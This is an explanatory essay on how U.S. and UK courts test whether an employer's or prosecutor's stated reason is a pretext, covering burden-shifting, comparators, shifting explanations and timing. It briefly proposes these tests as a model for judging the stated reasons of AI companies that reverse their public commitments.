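# Legal tests of pretext as a model for judging organizational explanations

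## What courts mean by pretext

In United States law, a pretext is a false reason that someone gives for a decision to hide the real one. Much of the case law comes from employment discrimination suits. In an invented example, a warehouse fires a packer named Ruth. Her manager says he fired her for lateness, and time-clock records show that she came in late nine times in three months. They also show that two men on her shift came in late fourteen and seventeen times, but the manager kept them both. Ruth suspects that he fired her because she is a woman. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids that. It does not forbid firing people for lateness, so whether the firing violated the statute depends on which reason the manager acted on.

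Judges face the same problem when they review government agencies, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 with the plan to add a citizenship question to the census.

People who follow artificial intelligence companies also have to judge whether a stated reason is the real one, but without a court to decide the question. Some of these companies have made public commitments and later dropped them, weakened them or acted against them (a "reversal") when doing so also served their commercial interest. The companies gave other reasons. The commercial benefit alone proves little, because a company can profit from a decision and still have made it for the reason it gave. But legislators, journalists, customers and the companies' own staff have to decide how far to believe those reasons, and most of them cannot make a company hand over its emails or an executive testify under oath.

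### The reason given and the reason acted on

An organization's stated reason for a decision is the one it gives, and its operative reason is the one that actually led to the decision. In an honest firing, the two are the same. The manager fires Ruth because she keeps arriving late, and tells her so. A stated reason is a pretext when it was not an operative reason and the speaker gives it to hide the one that was. If the manager wanted Ruth off the shift because she was a woman, then looked for a reason he could put in a letter and settled on her time-clock record, lateness is a pretext, even though she really was late nine times.

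Jury instructions describe pretext bluntly. The Third Circuit's *Instructions for Employment Discrimination Claims Under Title VII* (2025), model texts for trial judges under the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, explain pretext as an "excuse". They let jurors consider whether the employer's reason is "merely a cover-up for discrimination". Draft instructions for the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, define pretext as "a lie, specifically a phony reason for some action".

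A phony reason can hide many motives, and only some of them are illegal. Suppose the manager fired Ruth to free her job for his nephew and wrote "lateness" because that looked better. He lied, but Title VII does not prohibit favoring a nephew. *Pollard v. Rea Magnet Wire Company Inc* (1987) warned that it is easy to confuse "pretext for discrimination" with pretext in the everyday sense of any fabricated explanation, and a fabricated explanation with a mistake. A plaintiff (the person who sues) under Title VII has to prove discrimination as well as fabrication.

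Now suppose the manager believes his own explanation. He is uneasy about women in the warehouse but does not admit this to himself, so he notices Ruth's late mornings and overlooks the men's. Under oath he would give lateness as the reason and mean it. His explanation is a rationalization, a reason that the speaker sincerely believes although something else produced the decision. Here the cause is a bias, but in a business it may just as easily be an incentive. From outside, the rationalization looks like a pretext because the evidence is the same: the letter, the records and the two men who had worse attendance.

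Legal doctrine handles managers who are sincere but mistaken about their own motives awkwardly. In *Ray Forrester v. Rauland-Borg Corporation*, an opinion for the Seventh Circuit, Posner (2006) called a pretext "a deliberate falsehood", which would exclude the sincere manager. A page earlier, he had written that a reason is a pretext if it did not induce the employer to act, even if the employer had it in mind, which would seem to include the sincere manager. The two definitions agree about liars and about people who know their own motives, but they give different results for people who deceive themselves.

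A post hoc justification is a reason first produced after the decision. Suppose a manager fires Ruth on a Friday, after a quarrel, and gives no reason. Three weeks later Ruth complains, and someone in the personnel office pulls the time-clock records, finds nine late arrivals and writes them into the company's reply. Nobody had lateness in mind when Ruth was fired, so it cannot have influenced the decision. The person who found the records is not necessarily lying, because she may think they fully justify the firing. But if she knows about the quarrel and writes "lateness" to cover it up, her post hoc justification is also a pretext.

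### Good, true and operative

The warehouse's explanation raises the questions of whether lateness was a good reason to fire Ruth, whether she was late, and whether the manager fired her because of it. People tend to confuse these questions, partly because "the true reason" can mean either a reason that is factually accurate or the reason a person acted on. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. In the pretext version of the story, Ruth was late and lateness is a good reason to fire someone, but it isn't why the manager fired her. If instead the time clock was running twenty minutes fast and the manager believed it, his reason was false, but he still acted on it. And if he fires everyone, man or woman, the first time they arrive four minutes late, his reason is accurate and he acts on it, but it is a bad reason to fire someone.

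Pretext law is about the third question, whether the reason moved the decision. What matters, in Posner's phrase, is "not a good reason, but the true reason", where "true" means operative. An employer may be "mistaken, cruel, unethical, out of his head, or downright irrational" and still be telling the truth about why he acted. Posner imagined a harassment complaint that was pure invention. If the employer believed it, and fired the accused man for that and nothing else, there was no pretext. Lawyers call the principle the honest-belief rule: a reason sincerely held on reasonable grounds is not pretext, even if mistaken. (Posner's own wording is more generous to employers, since he would excuse an honest mistake "however dumb".)

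Posner was trying to clarify a formula that many courts recite, under which a plaintiff can show pretext by proving that the stated reason had no basis in fact, did not actually motivate the decision, or was insufficient to motivate it. He argued that the last branch is either redundant or wrong. It repeats the second branch if "insufficient" means that the reason did not in fact lead the employer to act, and it invites the court to judge the merits of the decision if it means that the reason should not have done so. The first branch can also mislead, because an employer may have acted on a baseless reason. The Seventh Circuit's draft instructions, which cite decisions as late as 2024, still list all three branches, but the last now reads "insufficient to warrant" the employer's actions. That wording is closer to the reading Posner rejected, and a juror could easily take it as permission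 to decide whether nine late mornings deserve dismissal.

Judges avoid that question because Title VII bans certain grounds for a decision and leaves the rest to management. The Third Circuit instructions tell jurors that they may not find discrimination merely because they think the employer's judgment harsh or unreasonable. But the quality of a reason can still be evidence of pretext. Powell, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), held that an employer's misjudgment of a candidate's qualifications does not in itself create liability, but may help show that the stated reason is a pretext. Jackson-Akiwumi (2026), in *Kellie Wilson v. AIM Specialty Health*, drew the same line for the Seventh Circuit, writing that courts assess a reason's veracity, not its wisdom, but that an employer who offers a "fishy" reason risks a jury not believing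 it. One of her examples was a store that said it had fired a worker for theft after he ate a few taco chips from an open bag in the break room. Few employers would fire anyone over a few chips, so the store may have had another reason. Evidence that it always fired people over trifles would weaken that inference.

The factual accuracy of a stated reason is also indirect evidence of pretext. If Ruth was never late, the manager either made a mistake or invented the lateness, and the next question is what information he had when he decided.

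The two men with worse records are comparators, meaning similar people whom the same organization treated differently. Their treatment suggests that the manager could tolerate lateness and so had some other motive, though it doesn't show whether the lateness charge was accurate or had merit. Posner regarded unequal treatment as evidence that the stated reason was not the real one. It isn't proof, because differences in treatment can have innocent causes. The men may have had a different supervisor, or permission to start late, or the warehouse may have tightened its rules after their bad months and before Ruth's. In *Hartwell v. Spencer* (2019) the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court in Atlanta, described a firefighter who, according to his chief, was late for almost every shift and for years rarely got more than a verbal reprimand. Then, in about 2011, the department made two changes that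 drew more attention to his lateness. Comparing his early years with his last ones would show different treatment of the same conduct, but the changes are a possible explanation that has nothing to do with race.

A decision can also be made for more than one reason. The Third Circuit committee gives the example of an employer that fires women who steal office supplies but not men who do. The theft is part of the reason for the firing, but sex is still what the committee calls a "determinative factor", because the employer would not have fired the women if they had been men. Such a factor is more often called a but-for cause. Ruth's firing may be similar. She might have kept her job if she had been punctual, and she would have kept it despite her lateness if she had been a man. Lawyers speak of mixed motives when an acceptable and an unacceptable reason both contributed to a decision.

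### How a lawsuit tests a reason

Nobody can inspect the manager's mind, so much depends on which side bears each of two legal burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer a reason or some evidence, without having to convince anyone. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

In a typical discrimination suit, the worker first makes a prima facie case, an initial showing that the decision is suspicious enough to require an explanation. This is the first of three steps, and it puts a burden of production on the employer. Powell required the employer to state its reasons clearly, in reasonable detail and through admissible evidence; a lawyer's argument is not enough. The employer does not have to persuade the court that it acted for those reasons. Scalia, writing for the majority in *St. Mary's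 Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), explained that the judge does not assess credibility at this stage and asks only whether the evidence, taken as true, would permit a finding that the employer had a lawful reason. A manager who testifies "I fired her because she was late" therefore meets the burden of production even if nobody believes him. The burden of persuasion stays with the worker throughout.

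The plaintiff must ordinarily prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. This is the default standard in American civil cases. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about overtime pay, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the default lets the two sides share the risk of error about equally, and that it also applies to Title VII suits. Courts require stronger proof, usually "clear and convincing" evidence, when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases such as when the government tries to take away a person's citizenship.

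A short calculation shows why equal risk puts the threshold at one half. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that Ruth's claim is right. A ruling for Ruth is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a ruling for the warehouse is wrong with probability p. Let A be the harm from a wrong ruling against the warehouse and B the harm from a wrong ruling against Ruth. Ruling for Ruth has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)A is less than pB, which means p is greater than A/(A + B). If the harms are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If a wrong ruling against the warehouse were three times as bad as one against Ruth, the threshold would be 3/4.

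A verdict is also limited evidence of anyone's honesty, because it requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Scalia thought it imprudent to call a party a liar because a court had disbelieved it by a bare preponderance of the evidence, especially when the party is a company that has to rely on an employee's account of his own state of mind.

Before trial, each side can use discovery, the court-enforced power to obtain the other side's documents and sworn testimony. Ruth's lawyer can demand the time-clock records for the whole shift, the messages between the manager and the personnel office, and every draft of the dismissal letter, and can question the manager under oath. Dates on those papers may show whether anyone mentioned lateness before the firing. Discovery is also part of why the employer's first burden can be so light. The lower court in Burdine's case had feared that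 an employer who only had to state a reason could make one up. Powell answered that the reason must be specific enough for the plaintiff to challenge, that employers will usually want to prove it anyway, and that the plaintiff has broad discovery and access to the files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates such complaints. In *E.M.D. Sales* the workers pointed out that employers control much of the evidence. The Court accepted that employers hold "most of the cards" in Title VII cases too, and kept the ordinary standard of proof.

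Many suits end after discovery at summary judgment, when a judge rules without a trial because no important fact is in real dispute. The judge reads the evidence in the light most favorable to the party resisting the ruling, usually the worker, and asks whether a reasonable jury could find for that party, not who is probably right. Ruth could meet this test more easily than the one at trial, but she would still need evidence of pretext. Jackson-Akiwumi accepted that jurors could find that Kellie Wilson's supervisor disliked her, and could think the company's reasoning about her pay and promotion faulty. Wilson still got no trial, because nothing in her evidence would let a jury infer that the company's reasons were lies meant to hide racial discrimination.

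Two court cases over lateness had opposite outcomes at this stage. In *Luke v. University Health* (Eleventh Circuit, 2021), the employer had documented 32 late arrivals in a year. The worker said she knew of white colleagues who had kept their jobs after similar violations, but the trial court granted summary judgment to the employer. *Allegedly Tardy Worker Advances Discrimination Claim* (Achille, 2018) describes a worker whose employer counted more than 50 late arrivals or absences in one year. That claim went forward to trial, amid allegations that the employer had applied its attendance rules inconsistently.

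## How burden-shifting makes an employer state and defend its reason

The three steps that Ruth's suit would follow come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Lawyers call the procedure the McDonnell Douglas test. They also call it burden-shifting, because the duty to produce evidence passes from the worker to the employer and back. Courts use it when a worker has only circumstantial evidence of discrimination, which is usually the case because few managers put a discriminatory reason for firing someone in writing.

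### Percy Green and the stall-in

McDonnell Douglas built aircraft in St. Louis and employed more than 30,000 people. Percy Green, a Black civil rights activist, worked there as a mechanic and laboratory technician from 1956 until August 1964, when the company laid him off in a general workforce reduction. Green said that the layoff and the company's hiring practices were racist. He joined a protest, the "stall-in", in which drivers planned to block five main roads to the plant during the morning rush. On each road, four cars were to stop side by side and stay there for an hour with their doors locked. Green stopped his car at about seven and refused to move it. The police towed it, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic and was fined. In July 1965 someone chained and padlocked the front door of a downtown office building with company employees inside. Green chaired the group picketing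 the building and knew about the chain in advance, but there was no evidence that he helped put it there.

Three weeks later the company advertised for mechanics. Green applied, and the company turned him down, citing the stall-in and the "lock-in." He sued. The trial judge dismissed his race discrimination claim on a procedural ground and found that the company had refused him solely because of the illegal demonstrations. The appeals court revived the claim and said the company's reason carried little weight because it was "subjective." Powell, who later wrote the *Burdine* opinion, used the case to set out an order of proof for the new trial.

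At the first step, Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that the company rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. He could do this easily because the company wanted mechanics, kept looking for them after it rejected him, and acknowledged that his past work had been satisfactory. This evidence rules out two ordinary explanations for a rejection, that the applicant couldn't do the work and that there was no work to do, though almost none of it bears directly on race. Powell added that what an employee has to show could vary with the facts of the case. Ruth, for example, was fired, so she would not have to prove that she had applied for a job.

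At the second step, the company gave the stall-in as its reason for not rehiring Green, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough. Title VII does not require an employer to rehire someone who has deliberately broken the law to disrupt its business. Powell saw no need to decide what part Green had played in the lock-in.

The third step was Green's chance to show that the stall-in was a pretext. Powell thought the most useful evidence would be that the company had kept or rehired white employees whose actions against it were as serious as the stall-in. He also mentioned how the company had treated Green when he worked there, how it had reacted to his lawful activism, and its general record of employing minorities, including statistics. He warned that statistics about a whole workforce might not settle why the company rejected one man. Green could also win if the company really had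 rejected him for the stall-in but held such conduct only against Black applicants.

Although Green had won in the Supreme Court, the judge at the new trial again found for the company, and the appeals court affirmed in 1976.

### Why an unexplained rejection is suspicious

The first step requires little proof, and Powell did not explain at length why it should oblige an employer to answer. Rehnquist explained why in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978). Furnco relined blast furnaces with heat-resistant brick and had no permanent force of bricklayers. The superintendent it appointed for each job hired people he knew to be competent or whom others had recommended. Three Black bricklayers applied for work at the gate of one site. Furnco conceded that they were fully qualified, but the superintendent never hired two of them and hired the third only long after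 he first applied.

Rehnquist agreed that the three had made a prima facie case. He wrote that experience shows people do not usually act in a totally arbitrary way, "especially in a business setting". An employer that rejects a qualified applicant for an open job therefore probably has a reason. If the evidence rules out every legitimate reason, an illegitimate one such as race becomes more likely than not.

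The argument depends heavily on the employer's silence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 100 rejected applicants, 50 were unqualified, 30 applied when there was no vacancy, 12 were rejected for some other lawful reason, such as a stronger rival, and 8 were rejected because of race. An applicant who shows that she was qualified and that there was a vacancy rules out the two largest groups. Twenty applicants remain, and the chance of discrimination has risen from 8% to 40%, which is still less than half. But an employer with a lawful reason will nearly always give it. If 11 of the 12 employers with a lawful reason give it, and 4 of the 8 who discriminated invent one, then four of the five employers who say nothing discriminated, compared with four of the fifteen who give a reason.

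The true proportions are unknown, and if discrimination were more common, the first step alone might raise its probability above one half. Still, the law treats employers who offer a reason and those who don't in much the way the calculation supports. If the court believes the worker's evidence and the employer offers no reason, the worker wins. If the employer offers one, the case moves to the third step, where the task is to tell the four liars from the eleven honest employers.

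The appeals court in *Furnco* treated the prima facie case as though it proved discrimination. It then designed a better hiring procedure for the company, with written applications that the superintendent would compare with what he knew of other bricklayers. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Rehnquist wrote that nobody had yet proved a violation and that courts are generally less competent than employers to reorganize a business. Because the company's motive was still in question, the company could also offer evidence about it. Black bricklayers had worked 13.3% of the days on the job, while minority workers made up 5.7% of the bricklayers in the local labor force. Rehnquist considered such figures relevant but not conclusive, since an employer with a balanced workforce can still reject one person because of race.

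### Fixing one reason that can be checked

Rehnquist's wording left unclear how much the employer had to do at the second step. He wrote that the employer had the burden of "proving" that it acted on a legitimate consideration, and a few sentences later that it need only "articulate" a reason. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas and the one *Burdine* came from, required the employer to prove its reason.

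Burdine worked in a Texas state agency's job-training program, which the federal Department of Labor funded and was about to close. To save the program, the agency agreed to appoint a permanent director and reorganize the staff. Burdine applied for the directorship, but B. R. Fuller, who ran the agency, gave it to a man from another division. Fuller also fired Burdine and two others, and kept a man as the program's only professional employee. He testified that the three did not work well together and that fixing this would make the program run better.

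The appeals court held that the agency had to prove this explanation by a preponderance of the evidence and show with objective evidence that the man it kept was better qualified than Burdine. Powell rejected both requirements. Because the burden of persuasion stays with the worker, the employer's evidence only has to raise a genuine dispute about whether she is right. If a judge who has heard Fuller and Burdine cannot tell which account of the firing is more likely, Burdine loses. Powell thought the demand for better qualifications also changed what Title VII prohibits. An employer may choose freely between two equally qualified people as long as it doesn't choose on a forbidden ground, but the appeals court's rule would have required it to choose the woman over an equally qualified man.

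The worker bears the burden of persuasion, but in return she gets a definite claim to attack. Before Fuller testified, Burdine would have had to anticipate every lawful reason he might have had, from the budget to her attendance. Afterwards she could concentrate on whether the three had quarreled, whether anyone had complained about it at the time, and whether the man who stayed was any easier to work with. Powell wanted courts to judge the employer's explanation partly by how well it lets the worker do this, so a vague one is not enough. If Ruth's manager says that she "wasn't a good fit", her lawyer has very little to check. If he says that she was late nine times in three months, her lawyer can compare that with the time clock and with the two men's records. The manager has also committed himself, and people will notice if he later gives a different reason.

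Once the employer has stated its reason, the court no longer has to presume discrimination, but it can still consider the evidence from the first step. Powell thought that this evidence and a good cross-examination would sometimes be enough to discredit the employer. He gave the worker two ways to win. She can convince the court that discrimination is the likelier motive, or she can discredit the employer's explanation as "unworthy of credence". *Hicks* and later cases addressed how much a disbelieved explanation proves by itself.

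### Lighter and heavier burdens

Courts use a similar sequence in jury selection but demand less at the second step. In many American trials, each side may use "peremptory" strikes to remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the prosecutor used them to remove all four Black people from the jury pool, and an all-white jury convicted James Batson of burglary. Powell, again writing for the Supreme Court, adapted the procedure from the job discrimination cases. The defendant first shows circumstances that suggest the strikes were based on race. The prosecutor then gives a race-neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether the defendant has proved purposeful discrimination.

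*Purkett v. Elem* (1995) showed how little the prosecutor's explanation has to contain. A Missouri prosecutor said he had struck a Black man from the jury because the man had long, unkempt hair, a mustache and a beard. A federal appeals court held that a prosecutor had to give at least a plausible reason for thinking such a trait would affect the man's work as a juror. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a reason given at the second step may be silly or superstitious as long as it is not racial, and that a judge considers whether it is believable only at the third step. Stevens objected in dissent that this made the second step nearly worthless.

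He had a point, because the explanation about hair did little of what Powell wanted an employer's explanation to do. Anyone in the courtroom could see that the man had long hair, but the only way to test whether that was why the prosecutor struck him was to look for white jurors with long hair whom the prosecutor had kept. The judge also has to rule during jury selection, usually without documents or sworn testimony, so the ruling depends heavily on whether the prosecutor seems honest. Some states have since adopted stricter rules.

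British law puts a heavier burden on the employer because it shifts the burden of persuasion, which in the United States stays with the worker. Under section 136 of the Equality Act 2010, the worker must first establish facts from which an employment tribunal could conclude, in the absence of any other explanation, that the employer discriminated. The tribunal must then find discrimination unless the employer shows that there was none. In *Igen v Wong* (2005), which dealt with an earlier version of the rule, the Court of Appeal in London said that the employer must prove that the forbidden ground played no part at all in its decision, and that the tribunal should normally expect strong evidence because the employer usually holds the facts. If Ruth's warehouse were in Leeds, and a tribunal that had reached the second stage could not decide whether lateness was the manager's real reason, the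 warehouse would lose, whereas in Ohio Ruth would lose.

In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that a worker must still prove the initial facts on the balance of probabilities before the burden shifts to the employer. Royal Mail had rejected Efobi, one of its postmen, who was born in Nigeria, for more than thirty jobs in information technology. At the tribunal it called managers who knew how its recruitment worked, but none of the people who had rejected him. A tribunal may hold a witness's absence against an employer when common sense supports doing so, but it doesn't have to, and Efobi lost. A British employer can therefore win without giving any explanation when the worker's own evidence is weak.

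### The dispute over the test

American judges have complained about the McDonnell Douglas test almost from the beginning. In 1979 the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, wrote that its subtleties were causing difficulty for judges at every level. The Supreme Court has kept using it, notably in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management job at the state agency that runs Ohio's juvenile prisons. The agency hired a lesbian woman instead, demoted Ames, and gave her old position to a gay man. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, said that Ames's prima facie case would ordinarily have been easy to make. But it also required members of a majority group to show "background circumstances", meaning evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court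 unanimously rejected this extra requirement because Title VII protects "any individual" on the same terms.

In a footnote, the justices assumed without deciding that the test applies at summary judgment, the stage where courts now mainly use it. Thomas (2025), in *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, pointed out that Powell designed the test for trials before a judge alone, since workers had no right to a jury under Title VII until 1991. In a separate opinion in *Ames*, which Gorsuch joined, Thomas listed situations in which the Supreme Court has since said the test does not apply: when a worker has direct evidence of discrimination, when she alleges mixed motives, when a judge decides whether her complaint is detailed enough to proceed, and when a judge reviews a verdict. The Court has also strongly suggested keeping the test out of jury instructions because it confuses people. By Thomas's account,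 the Court has never held that the test is suitable for summary judgment under Title VII.

Thomas objects generally that the Court invented the test without any basis in the text of the statute. His *Ames* opinion adds four objections to using it at summary judgment. One is that it sets the wrong standard of proof. To get a trial, a worker has to show only a genuine dispute about the facts, but the test as usually stated requires her to "prove" pretext by a preponderance of the evidence, which is the standard for winning at trial.

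Thomas also argues that the test leaves out valid claims. Since 1991 Title VII has expressly made an employer liable if race or sex was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even when other factors contributed. Suppose Ruth's manager fired her partly for being late and partly for being a woman. Lateness was one of his real reasons and not a pretext, so a judge who looks only for pretext might dismiss a claim that the statute allows.

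He next objects to the line between direct and circumstantial evidence. The distinction has no legal effect in most civil suits, but here judges have to draw it to decide whether the test applies. If Ruth's manager once said that women never last in the warehouse, lawyers could spend months arguing over whether the remark is direct or circumstantial evidence.

The last objection is that the test confuses courts. Thomas quoted more than a dozen opinions to show this, including two that his current colleagues Gorsuch and Kavanaugh wrote as appeals judges. Gorsuch wrote that the test had proved "of limited value", and Kavanaugh called its first step "a largely unnecessary sideshow". Courts also disagree on whether a worker must complete that step at summary judgment. The Seventh Circuit has required it, while Kavanaugh's former court in Washington tells trial judges to skip it once the employer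 has given its reason.

Thomas used Ronald Hittle's case to show how the confusion can do harm. Hittle, a Christian, was the fire chief of Stockton, California. His supervisor told him to attend a leadership training program and then criticized him for choosing a religious one. An outside investigator questioned him at length about his faith, and two of the four "most serious" acts of misconduct in the investigator's report concerned attendance at the religious event. The city fired him for the reasons in the report. The lower courts gave the city summary judgment because they found too little evidence of pretext, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thomas, again joined by Gorsuch, dissented. He thought Hittle probably had enough evidence for a trial.

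The case shows that judges disagreed about Hittle, since several appeals judges also thought he deserved a trial. It is weaker evidence that the test caused the disagreement, because a judge who believed that no reasonable jury could doubt the city's reasons would have ruled for the city under the ordinary summary judgment rule too.

The test can reasonably be defended. An employer asking for summary judgment can argue that the worker has no evidence of a discriminatory motive, and she seldom has a document that states one. Under the first step, ordinary facts, such as good qualifications and an unfilled job, count as evidence of motive even if the judge is skeptical. The second step puts an employer that gives no reason at a disadvantage. Discovery would usually bring out the reason anyway, but it would not by itself settle what the judge should do if the employer gives none. Thomas's first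 two objections are largely about misuse of the test. Rehnquist wrote in *Furnco* that the method was "never intended to be rigid", and a court can let a worker prove her claim another way, as some appeals courts already do with a "convincing mosaic" of evidence. Thomas himself described how to repair the standard of proof, by requiring only enough evidence to create a genuine dispute about whether the stated reason was pretextual. The confusion over the test is harder to defend, since judges have had fifty years to clear it up. Dropping the test would probably change little for a worker with strong evidence of pretext, but it could help one whose employer had a real reason as well as a discriminatory one.

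Lawyers have accepted Thomas's invitation to challenge the test, so far without success. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a former fast-food manager who raised questions about the test and pretext at summary judgment (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Denies Former Manager's Petition Questioning Retaliation Evidence*, 2025). Julio Licinio, who had sued a New York state medical university, asked the Court to overrule *McDonnell Douglas*. His lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for limited government, said he had evidence of retaliation, including suspicious timing and a university representative's admission about why it demoted him. They argued that employers always offer some lawful reason, and that making workers prove it pretextual demands more than Title VII does. The Court refused the case on January 12, 2026, without requiring the New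 York defendants to respond (Nelson Mullins, *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*).

Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test* reported that two more petitions to abandon the test were due before the justices on September 28, 2026. William Shelton had sued a public housing authority in Ohio. Emily Laughlin, a probationary employee of Miami-Dade County's animal services department, had sued under the federal disability law, where courts use the same test. Later that autumn the Court refused to hear the case of a Black career counselor who said that a government contractor had fired her because of her race. Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* described this as another refusal to revisit the 1973 framework. When the Court agrees to decide a question, it usually holds other petitions that raise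 it until it has ruled, so the refusal suggests that it had not taken up the question in Shelton's or Laughlin's case either. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling that the lower court was right. Four of the nine justices must vote to accept a case, and only Thomas and Gorsuch joined the *Hittle* dissent.

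## Signs that a stated reason is not the real one

Once an employer has given its reason, the worker has to show that the reason was a pretext, usually without an admission. Judges therefore look for signs such as the employer changing its explanation, treating similar people better, acting soon after the worker did something it resented, skipping its usual steps, or keeping internal documents that contradict what it told the court. None of these signs proves pretext. Each is evidence only because it is more common when a stated reason is false than when it is honest, and it is weaker evidence the more often honest organizations show it too.

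### Explanations that change

An invented reason is harder to keep up than a real one, which a manager only has to remember. The manager has to keep it consistent with facts that may come out later, and may need another if it fails. Suppose Ruth's manager writes "lateness" in her dismissal letter, then tells the state unemployment office that the company abolished her job. When her lawyer discovers that the warehouse hired a replacement a week after she was fired, the manager testifies that she was rude to a truck driver. An employer could lawfully fire someone for rudeness, but if that was why he fired Ruth, it is hard to see why he left it out of the letter.

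The Third Circuit set out a widely quoted test for evidence of pretext in *Fuentes v. Perskie* (1994). A worker can get past summary judgment by pointing to "weaknesses, implausibilities, inconsistencies, incoherencies, or contradictions" in the employer's reasons, if those flaws would let a reasonable jury disbelieve the reasons. Showing a contradiction requires a second statement or a fact that conflicts with the stated reason, but an implausible reason can be disbelieved on its own, such as a store's claim that it fired a man over a few taco chips.

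Luis Fuentes lost under the test that is named after him. He ran the affirmative action division of the New Jersey Casino Control Commission. In 1990 a new chairman, Steven Perskie, responded to a shrinking budget with a plan that cut the staff from 542 to 446 and eliminated Fuentes's division. Fuentes, who is Puerto Rican, was one of 26 applicants to head the smaller unit that replaced it. The commission interviewed five of them and chose someone else by four votes to one. Fuentes showed that the previous chairman had always been satisfied with his work, and that one commissioner credited him with turning the division around. But a new chairman can think less of an employee than the previous one did without contradicting himself. The court found that Fuentes had not cast enough doubt on any of the commission's reasons.

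Honest explanations can change too. A witness may give more detail than the original letter did, and "poor attendance" in March does not contradict "late nine times" in June. Two officials who made a decision together may each remember the part that mattered to them. Some employers write "restructuring" to spare a worker embarrassment, which makes the letter false but does not make the dismissal discriminatory. A change is more suspicious when the two reasons cannot both be true, or when the employer gives the new one just after someone has disproved the old one.

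### Similar people treated differently

If a reason really drove a decision, the same people should have acted on it in similar cases. The best-known comparison of this kind comes from jury selection, where prosecutors have had to explain strikes that appear racially motivated since *Batson*. Thomas Miller-El, a Black man, stood trial in Dallas in 1986 for murdering a hotel employee. Prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 Black people who had qualified for his jury, and he received a death sentence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), Justice Souter compared the Black people prosecutors had struck with the white people they had accepted.

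The prosecutors struck Billy Jean Fields, who strongly supported the death penalty. The prosecutor said that Fields would vote for death only if he thought the defendant was beyond rehabilitation. Fields had said that he could impose the death penalty whether or not rehabilitation was possible. But the prosecutors accepted Sandra Hearn, a white woman who said she believed in the death penalty for criminals who could not be rehabilitated. If that view was their real concern, they had more reason to strike Hearn than Fields. When the defense pointed out the misquotation, the prosecutor brought up a conviction of Fields's brother, which he had not mentioned before. Miller-El won by six votes to three.

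The justices disagreed about how similar two potential jurors must be for a comparison to count. Thomas, dissenting, wanted a comparator to match the struck juror on every reason the prosecutor gave. A white juror who shared the views attributed to Fields but had no convicted relative would not count. Souter replied that "potential jurors are not products of a set of cookie cutters", and that requiring identical people would make *Batson* useless. Thomas's rule would also reward prosecutors for listing more reasons, since each one leaves fewer possible matches. But a very loose rule would allow misleading comparisons. In a pool of a hundred people, somebody will resemble the struck juror in almost any single respect, and the prosecutor may have kept that person for some other good reason. Many of the comparisons were not raised at trial, when the prosecutors could have explained them.

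Judges have disagreed about how similar employees must be before unequal treatment suggests discrimination. Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective in Union City, Georgia, had once had a small heart attack, so her doctor advised against the Taser shock that her police department began requiring in training. The chief put her on unpaid leave and fired her within weeks. Lewis compared herself to two white men who had failed fitness tests. The department had given them 90 days to improve. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the full Eleventh Circuit held that comparators must be "similarly situated in all material respects", which usually means that they did much the same thing, under the same rule and supervisor, and had similar records. The two men did not qualify because they had failed a different requirement under a different policy. Judge Rosenbaum, dissenting, thought it enough that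 all three were officers who could not meet a physical requirement of the job.

The stated reason is a fair guide to which differences between employees are material. If the warehouse says it fired Ruth for lateness, it matters whether the two men were late as often and whether the same manager knew about it, but it hardly matters that one of them drove a forklift. His job matters a good deal if the warehouse says it fired her because a late packer holds up the whole line, since a late forklift driver may not.

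### Timing

A reaction usually follows soon after its cause, so a dismissal a few days after a complaint looks like retaliation. Title VII forbids employers to punish people for complaining about discrimination, and much of the law on timing comes from such cases. The inference holds only if the complaint came first and the decision-maker knew about it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the worker's claim failed on both requirements.

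Breeden, who worked for a school district in Nevada, complained about a sexual remark at a meeting, filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in August 1995, and sued on April 1, 1997. Nine days later an assistant superintendent, George Ann Rice, told the director of Breeden's union that she was thinking of transferring Breeden, and the transfer took place in May. Breeden's only evidence that the suit had prompted the transfer was this timing. But the district did not receive the court papers until April 11, the day after Rice spoke to the union director. Rice swore that she had not known of the suit before then, and Breeden did not dispute this, so the suit could not have given Rice the idea.

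The justices rejected the appeals court's view that the transfer was suspicious because it took place a month after Rice learned of the suit. An employer does not have to suspend a plan because a worker sues, and going ahead with one that it was already considering is "no evidence whatever of causality", even if it had not made a final decision. The 1995 charge did not help Breeden either, because it came 20 months before the transfer. The justices noted that courts which accept timing alone as evidence of causality require the events to be "very close" in time, and cited cases in which three and four months were too long.

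The phrase "no evidence whatever" goes slightly too far as a general rule. A manager who is undecided about a transfer may decide to go ahead because the employee sues. The suit would then be a but-for cause of the transfer, even though the plan came first. Breeden had nothing to suggest that this had happened, and Rice's remark to someone outside management showed that the plan existed by that date. An earlier plan is weaker evidence for the employer when the only support for it is a manager's later testimony.

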